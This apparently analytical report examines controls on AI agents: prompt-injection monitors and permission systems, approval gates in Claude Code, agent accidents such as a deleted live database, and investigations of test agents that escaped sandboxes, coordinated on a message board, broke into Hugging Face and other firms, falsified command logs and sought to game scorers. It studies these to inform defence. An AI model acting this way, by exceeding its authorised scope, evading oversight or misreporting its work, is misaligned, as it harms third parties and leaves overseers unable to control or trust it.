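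The guarantee also does not hold when several CaMeL agents work together, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with their joint version, which completed somewhat fewer tasks.

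### Prompts, monitors and reviewers compared

Each of these systems comes with its own tests, which makes them hard to compare. In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues put several kinds of defence through the same 13 tasks, with 12 simulated tools. They included four monitors of increasing strength:

- A tool allow-list permits certain tools and ignores how the agent uses them.
- Simple argument checks also look at values such as the recipient or the file name.
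- Hardened argument checks do the same but allow for values written in unusual ways.
- Task-bound permissions allow only the specific actions that the user's request calls for, and restrict where confidential data can go.

The researchers first tested the monitors without a model, on 33 harmful calls that would have worked if not blocked. They then ran two small open Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, through 156 attack episodes for each defence. The table gives the number of harmful calls each monitor would have let through and the share of episodes in which the attacker achieved their goal.

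| Defence | Harmful calls let through (of 33) | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | – | 65% | 55% |
| Marked outside text plus a detector model | – | 10% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

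With the strongest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of episodes. Although the models were this unreliable, the system around them let through only 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks. This is direct evidence against premise 3 of the original argument, which requires the component that proposes the action to be predictable.

All the attacks that succeeded came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report on pressure readings and the planted text told it to write a false one. Each of the 13 tasks accounts for 12 of the 156 episodes, so the larger model appears to have falsified the report all 12 times. The average of 7.7 per cent therefore does not reflect the result on any single task. The monitor stopped the other 12 kinds of attack completely but had no effect on this one, because its rules do not distinguish a false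 report from a true one.

The monitor also helped when nobody was attacking. The smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40 per cent of ordinary episodes with no defence and in none with task-bound permissions, which also raised its task completion from 50 to 71 per cent. The larger model made no unauthorised calls in ordinary episodes and completed 99 per cent of its tasks with or without the permissions.

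With the larger model, the detector did better than any monitor. But the attacks in these runs were fixed in advance, and in earlier studies that Aljumaily and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted to their target defeated most defences that rely on the model itself. The strongest monitor also had an unfair advantage, because its permissions match the list that the researchers used to decide what counted as unauthorised. An operator in the field would have to write the permissions without such a list. Nobody has shown that the same rates apply to models much larger than these two.

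All of the comparison's findings on human review come from simulated reviewers. The researchers assumed a reviewer who catches at most 90 per cent of bad requests and gets worse as requests accumulate. They also assumed a fully compromised model, which follows every planted instruction and keeps trying. With a reviewer but no monitor, this model eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired approved one in 92.6 per cent of episodes.

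No severe action succeeded behind the strongest monitor. Adding a reviewer for the most dangerous tools changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every bad call to them. Average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale when milder actions also needed the reviewer's approval after the agent had read untrusted text. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that human review helps only behind a monitor.

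The "only" in this conclusion is too strong. In the same simulation, a reviewer without a monitor cut the success rate of a single attack from 63 to 18 per cent, and real people in Yan's study blocked about 60 per cent of unrequested actions with no monitor at all. The simulated reviewer fails because the model can keep asking without consequence. When the researchers allowed only one approval request per episode, severe actions fell from 100 to 17 per cent. A real reviewer might well stop the model after the third suspicious request. The conclusion is more persuasive on the division of labour, in which code handles whatever a rule can express and people check the rest, such as whether a report is true.

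### What limits cost

A stricter monitor stops more unwanted actions but also more legitimate work. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work for Redpanda, which has its own version of the system they tested, so they have an interest in the result. Their monitor checks each outgoing call and filters the response, so it can remove secrets before the model reads them. The owner of the data sets the maximum that any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can only narrow this. In a military version, lawyers could set the outer limit and the planners of each operation could tighten it.

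In 3,621 trials with four models, the share in which protected data reached the agent or a forbidden action went through fell from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, down from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. The agents should not have done some of the lost work, and the researchers estimate that the share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. In four trials, the agent still worked out a protected value that it had never been shown, using information it was allowed to see.

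An 18-point drop in completed work tempts people to loosen the rules, particularly during an operation that is going badly. The two-level design helps somewhat, because the people running the agent cannot raise the outer limit themselves.

### A wrapper for a penetration test

A penetration test is a legal break-in. The owner of a network pays specialists to attack it and report the weaknesses, and a contract sets out what they may do. Suppose the specialists use an agent and turn the contract into a wrapper with four rules:

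1. Connect only to the 16 addresses from 192.0.2.10 to 192.0.2.25.
2. Connect only between 22:00 and 06:00, by the wrapper's own clock.
3. Use only listed operations, such as looking for open services, testing a login or reading a file. The list includes nothing that deletes, overwrites or restarts.
4. Block everything else.

At 23:10 the agent asks to examine 192.0.2.14, and the wrapper allows it. The agent then finds a reference to 192.0.2.40 and asks to examine that too. The wrapper blocks the request, however good the agent's reasons may be. A request at 06:01 fails as well. (A slow operation that began at 05:59 would still be running, so the wrapper also has to cut open connections at six.)

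This provides the bound that the restated argument requires. Whatever the model produces, no connection through the wrapper can go to an unlisted address, and nobody needs to run 30,000 tests to support that claim. Like the theorem behind the Miller-Rabin test, this guarantee covers every case. It depends on the wrapper's code being correct and the agent having no other way onto the network, but engineers can check a few hundred lines of code far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

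The rules don't cover several things that could go badly wrong. One of the 16 addresses may belong to a hosting company's machine that serves the client's website and fifty others. If a test overloads the machine, all of them go down. The rules permit the agent to test logins, but many systems lock an account after a few failed attempts, so the agent could lock a hospital's night staff out of their records without using a destructive command. The specialists could add a limit on login attempts if they thought of it beforehand.

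The list may also be wrong. If the client mistypes an address, or one of the 16 now belongs to the dentist, the wrapper will always let the agent into the wrong computer and keep it out of the right one. A person who approves each connection from the same list would make the same mistake, so requiring human approval would help only if that person had another way to find out who owns the machine.

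The first rule also doesn't stop an agent that gains control of 192.0.2.14 from using that machine to connect to another one, because the wrapper checks only the agent's message, which goes to a permitted address. In a penetration test, the client can block such onward connections with its own network equipment. A military command has no such equipment inside an adversary's network, so the wrapper's guarantee there is strong for the first entry but much weaker for the movement that follows.

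### Why command lines are hard to govern

The third rule works because each operation does one known thing. Many agents instead have a general command line, which accepts any text, including commands to run programs that start other programs. A rule that searches for forbidden words will miss commands that have the same effect in different words, and it will block harmless commands that contain those words. A command's effect also depends on what is on the machine. Emptying a folder of temporary files is usually harmless, but it can delete important files if someone has stored them there.

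Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it will ever delete a file. A wrapper can stay safe by refusing every program it cannot analyse, but it would then refuse much of what makes a command line useful.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for agents that operate a web browser. Rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because a click at the same point on the screen might open a menu or send a payment. One proposed solution is to check the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what the click will do. For a command line, the equivalent is to let the agent type any command and have the operating system control which files its programs can open and which network addresses they can reach. This amounts to a sandbox, and sandboxes have failed in practice. It also requires control of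 the operating system, which an operator has on its own computers but not on an adversary's.

Aljumaily and colleagues are more optimistic, and count command-line actions among those whose possible forms an operator can list. That may be true in a factory where an agent needs a dozen routine commands, but it is hard to see how it could be true when an agent has to improvise during an intrusion. The operator can firmly limit the agent's actions by replacing the command line with a dozen fixed tools, but the agent can then do only what the designers foresaw, and a conventional program might do that just as well.

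### Checking a model's findings

Fixed code can also check what a model claims to have found. The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair security flaws without human help. The competition used real open-source software, whereas an earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs on an artificial computer design, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of the winning system. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours. The scored part contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

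To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, for example by making the program crash. The organisers' test code then ran the program on that input. *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes how checks added to the software confirmed that the input had triggered the flaw. Credit did not depend on whether the model had reasoned its way to the input or guessed it, or on whether it would find the same input again.

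The systems made plenty of false claims. For most teams, over 80 per cent of the submitted inputs were valid, but one team managed only 61.8 per cent. The scoring was lenient about this. If r is the share of a team's submissions that were correct, the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − r)⁴

so a team that was right half the time lost only about 6 per cent of its points. Leniency made sense because a wrong claim cost little more than the time it took to test it.

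Repairs were harder to check because a repair can stop the crash and pass all the program's usual tests without fixing the underlying fault. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers therefore also examined the repairs by hand after the contest. Two teams had fewer than a third of their repairs accepted. Automatic checks work well when success can be defined precisely, as with a crash, but less well when success means fixing the problem without breaking anything else.

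The ordinary code around the models was not very dependable either. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. One team's system failed permanently when its central computer ran out of memory, and two others probably fell behind because a very large project filled their disks. A wrapper can fail in the same way, so it should block every action when it stops working, as Millstone and colleagues built theirs to do.

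A military command could use the same method to prepare an operation. A model would search the command's own copy of the software that the adversary runs, and the command would keep only the few claims that pass the test. The model's errors would then do no harm, and its variation would be useful because each run might find something new. But a successful test shows only that a claim is true of the command's copy, not that the adversary has the same version or that the machine at the listed address still belongs to the adversary.

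## Records of AI agents in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people who run agents decide how much protection to put around them, and many use very little. Some of the fullest records of these decisions concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so its logs show how a human approval gate works when the reviewers are ordinary users who want to finish a job.

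### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for approval. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic concludes that many users approve by reflex.

The acceptance rate alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who caught every harmful request would still accept 99.9 per cent of all requests, and one who approved everything without reading it would accept 100 per cent. The important figure is the share of harmful requests that people accept, and the overall rate gives almost no information about it. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

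The company also notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read them. But a plan is a draft, and users may reject one just because they prefer another approach. They have much less reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people removing the approval step altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The 97 per cent figure excludes everything that users have told the agent not to ask about.

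People also require approval less often as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action.

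That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show that watching the agent prevents harm. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). These users were mainly trying to get a better result. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

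Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80 per cent appeared to have some safeguard, 73 per cent to involve a person, and 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. At that rate, an operator who required approval only for irreversible actions would receive about eight requests per 1,000 calls, few enough to examine properly. But people appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of calls on complex tasks, which included searching for unknown security flaws, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest tasks. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true rates of involvement may be lower.

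### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second language model, called a classifier, makes most of the decisions that used to go to the user. Fixed rules still let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. Anthropic says the classifier first gives a quick yes or no on each remaining action, and is told to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, it considers the action again at greater length. If it confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides. This limits the repeated attempts that wore down the simulated reviewers in Aljumaily and colleagues' comparison.

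The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent therefore cannot argue for approval, and text planted in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also cannot trace where a value came from. If the agent asks to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. A classifier of this design would also be unable to determine the source of a computer's address in an adversary's network.

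In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions, a choice that suits a coding product better than an operation against another state.

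In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Judging how far an authorisation extends would also be such a checker's most important task in an offensive operation.

When auto mode was a research preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It justified the August decision partly with a study of 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, a research vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never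 run. Anthropic reports that the testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers did much worse than the volunteers in the earlier experiments, who refused roughly half of the bad requests. One likely reason is that each session contained only one dangerous command, whereas over a third of the requests in those experiments were bad. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might check commands more carefully.

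The study also measured approval fatigue over longer sessions than those experiments could. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, but the drop is large.

In Anthropic's counts, the testers also refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through (5 per cent), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15 per cent). This suggests that the testers and the classifier did not make independent mistakes. Having these testers review the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A reviewer who saw only a few requests might be more alert.

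Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety system had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. At least one serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the gap does not show how much safer auto mode made the sessions.

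The company has a commercial interest in these comparisons, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Accidents with valid permissions

An agent can do serious damage without breaking into anything if it already has the necessary permissions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but by his account the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

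The agent could write to the live database when it should only have been able to read it. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no code withdrew the agent's write access when Lemkin announced it. The agent then wrongly told him that it could not restore the data, and he recovered the database by returning to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate developers' test databases from live ones.

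In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but when she tried it on her real inbox, it began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

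According to Yue, the real inbox contained too much text for the model to handle at once, so the software condensed the earlier part of the record and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent needed read access to her mail, but not the ability to delete it. No code made it wait for her approval, so that requirement applied only while her instruction remained in the model's context. She could probably recover most of the deleted messages, since mail services usually keep them in a trash folder for some weeks.

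This accident had little to do with randomness, because a perfectly repeatable model would also have lost the instruction once the inbox was large enough. The accident also shows that a live supervisor must be able to stop the agent from wherever they are.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar accidents among its own staff. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, but the agent deleted branches on the shared server. It could do this because it had the same access to the server as the user, and no code limited the clean-up to local copies. Developers can often restore a branch from a colleague's copy, though Anthropic does not say whether anyone needed to. In another example based on the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job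 with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to somebody else.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the losses in Lemkin's and Yue's cases without any improvement in the model, but they are easier to specify after a loss than before one. Lemkin's agent needed to change the database on other days, and an email assistant that can never delete anything is of limited use. Someone would have had to remember to change the permissions at the right moments, or write code to do it.

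### The Chinese vessel report

Restricting an AI system's tools would have made no difference in a military case from the spring of 2026, because the system only produced text. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes the case. While the United States was fighting Iran, an intelligence report that spread widely within its armed forces alleged that parts for a nuclear weapons programme were aboard a Chinese vessel in the Middle East, and the military prepared to intercept it.

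The claim was false. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. A Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with classified signals intelligence and public information, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report.

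Human review failed at least twice. The analyst missed the error, and according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate. It looked like any other report, so its format gave them no warning. Officials discovered the chatbot's part in it only when they looked more closely at the intelligence behind it. By then military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. The officials called off the operation, so the error only wasted effort, but nobody could have undone an armed boarding of a Chinese ship.

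The officials had time to recheck the finding because a boarding takes a while to prepare. If an analyst's report had misidentified a computer and an agent had been ready to act on the report, the agent could have entered that computer within seconds. A fixed rule could not have determined what the ship was carrying, but it could have blocked the release of any report that did not label AI-generated findings and link to the underlying evidence. Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military uses the technology.

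TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no information about which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* says CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. The whole account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the commands involved commented.

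Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. If true, this would be the same kind of error as the outdated address in the dentist example, but with lethal results. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

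### Why accidents give no failure rate

Only some accidents become public. Lemkin and Yue chose to publish theirs, but a company that loses its customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet, and a military command has stronger reasons. Companies also choose which successes to publish. Anthropic's August announcement describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including one that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. A company is unlikely to list the harmful actions a feature missed when announcing it as the new default.

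Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uneventful uses as well as a complete list of accidents. Anthropic's figure of 2.4 per cent is a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flags one session in ten and misses no seriously harmful action, about one auto-mode session in 400 contains such an action. If it flags one in 1,000, the rate is about one in 42,000. Both rates fit the published figure, but the first would alarm most companies and the second might not.

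Coding errors are also relatively easy to correct, because developers can test a program before they release it and usually notice and undo any damage. Anthropic warns that its findings may not carry over to fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Offensive cyber operations are such a field, and a much larger share of their actions would be irreversible than the 0.8 per cent in Anthropic's sample. However, a trained operator with written authorisation and few requests to consider might review them far better than a hurried developer. Military and intelligence services hold the logs that could settle this, but have not published them.

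## Investigations of agents that attacked systems outside their task

Armed forces have not published their logs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail how their agents broke into other organisations' computers while taking hacking tests. OpenAI disclosed its case first, followed by Anthropic, both in July 2026. Nobody had asked the agents to attack real systems outside the tests, and neither company realised at the time that this was happening.

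### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym. The test gives each agent a target program and one specified flaw in it. The agent passes if it uses that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its usual cyber classifiers to measure the most its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

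Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and no approved way to contact each other. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal package server, which could reach the internet on their behalf.

Agents had begun to misuse this server two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

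On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced it to the run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents' traffic took the server down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the extent of the break-in, rebuilt the server, revoked the login that all the agents shared and blocked the routes they had used. But its incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early the next day, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through it again.

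The agents also set up a new message board. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board by 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Agents entered Hugging Face's live systems the next day, and about 700 took part in the attack.

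OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 data-processing servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions, according to a blog post by Dubach.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI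 made the connection the next day, when its staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored. This was nine days after the agents got in and a week after Hugging Face shut out the last of them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins.

The alert came from another break-in, this time at OpenAI itself. Some agents exploited a publicly known operating-system flaw. Others, running on a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package server. The AISI incident was similar.

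### What the agents wrote about the attack

In the transcripts that METR read, agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another wrote that the attack was outside its scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had reported a few days earlier, in late July, that the agents had not known they were hacking and were just completing a task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

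A few agents showed restraint. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. When another asked the board whether it could use a hijacked account to email the owner of a private dataset, a third vetoed the idea as deceptive, but the break-in continued. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive: OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But the instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw, and they expected the scorer to read their records and catch them. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags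 they already had.

METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Many agents had both motives, and METR did not check this analysis closely. If METR is right, the agents treated the written rule against other methods as another obstacle to get around. They attacked a third party in the process.

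Some agents also coordinated the work and assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The threat of a failing score would have done little to deter them. One agent's discovery quickly became available to all the agents, which adds to the danger of correlated failure.

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified records of their commands. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones, so investigators can rely on a log only if the agent cannot write to it. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs available to its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different runs or different logs.

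### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computer. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompt also did not specify which systems were in scope.

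Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious impact. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company when it could not easily reach the simulated one. In all four, it identified the system as real but continued. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

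Mythos 5 published malicious code on the main public registry for Python software. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the company's database.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

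In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not. Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely as the others, but the case suggests a simple precaution of giving every agent a permitted way to report that it cannot finish.

### What 141,006 counts

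In its first post, Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. That is about one run in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks systems outside its task when it has the opportunity and a reason to do so.

The denominator covers every reviewed run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not the task gave it a reason to go online. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, and Anthropic does not say how many times it ran that exercise. If it was run 10 times, the model attacked the real company in 40 per cent of its runs, and if it was run 400 times, the figure is 1 per cent.

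The count of incidents was also too low, because Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts and the agent missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review turned up the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity, which is good evidence that such attacks are not common in Anthropic's tests. But seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is even less useful as a failure rate than one in 23,500, because so few of the added runs offered anything to attack.

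To learn more about the risk, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, acted in similarly harmful ways about 30 per cent of the time. These figures are weakened by the fact that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Still, a military command should give them more weight than the count of 141,006, because its own agents may find no authorised route to a target.

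### Which controls failed

The table covers these incidents and the break-in at OpenAI. The developers had switched off their cyber classifiers in all of them, and nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one.

| Case | Controls in place | What failed | Who noticed, and how soon | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | Sandbox with no direct internet access, package server, security monitoring | The package server gave agents a way out, and staff had let an earlier run continue after an alarm | Hugging Face cut access after about two days; OpenAI made the connection after nine | Code run on 41 servers, administrator's access, private code and data copied |
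| OpenAI's own research systems | Sandbox, rebuilt package server, security monitoring | A known flaw remained open, and keys left by earlier agents still worked | OpenAI, from an alert on the day the agents took over the cluster | Control of a research cluster; no effect on customer data |
| Real company with the fictional target's name (Opus 4.7) | Intended isolation, prompt saying there was no internet | The isolation was missing, and nobody was monitoring the runs live | Anthropic's July review, within four months | Live data copied, records deleted |
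| Public software registry (Mythos 5) | Same | Same | The registry removed the code in about an hour; Anthropic's July review found the cause | 15 systems ran the code, and the agent entered a security company's database |
| Unrelated company (internal research model) | Same | Same | The model stopped itself; Anthropic's July review found the run | Unauthorised access to an application |
| Other organisations (early Opus 4.6) | Same | Same, and the agent could not abandon the task | Anthropic, about seven months later | Unauthorised access |

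Outsiders' defences, not the developers' controls, ended the attack on Hugging Face and removed the malicious code from the registry. The first two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything. An operator therefore cannot count on victims to report its agents' mistakes, especially if the agents are trying to avoid detection.

### Misconfiguration and mistaken beliefs

Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. It says that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as planned. But misconfiguration explains how the agents could reach other people's systems, but not why they attacked them. It also explains less of the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI had blocked direct access and the agents got out through flaws in the package server that its maker did not know about.

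Anthropic also argued in July that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The attacks would then be an honest mistake caused by false information in the prompt. This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because that model recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a legitimate target anyway.

The later assessment weakened the explanation for Mythos 5 too. Early in its run, the model had written that publishing the code would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that it was not. Anthropic showed the results of the model's commands, one at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic also restarted the run from various points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model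 acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions. It concedes that its claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong, given that they were based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face transcripts, although agents that admit to exceeding their authority are more credible than those that offer an excuse.

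### Training that rewarded completion

OpenAI has the strongest evidence that training contributed. It reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to break out of the task's environment became more common as training continued. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Rewards like this would explain the increase, but OpenAI did not report training a comparable model without them.

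Anthropic looked for a similar cause and did not find one. Some training transcripts showed biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made it less common. The training explanation is therefore fairly strong for OpenAI's research model but uncertain for Claude.

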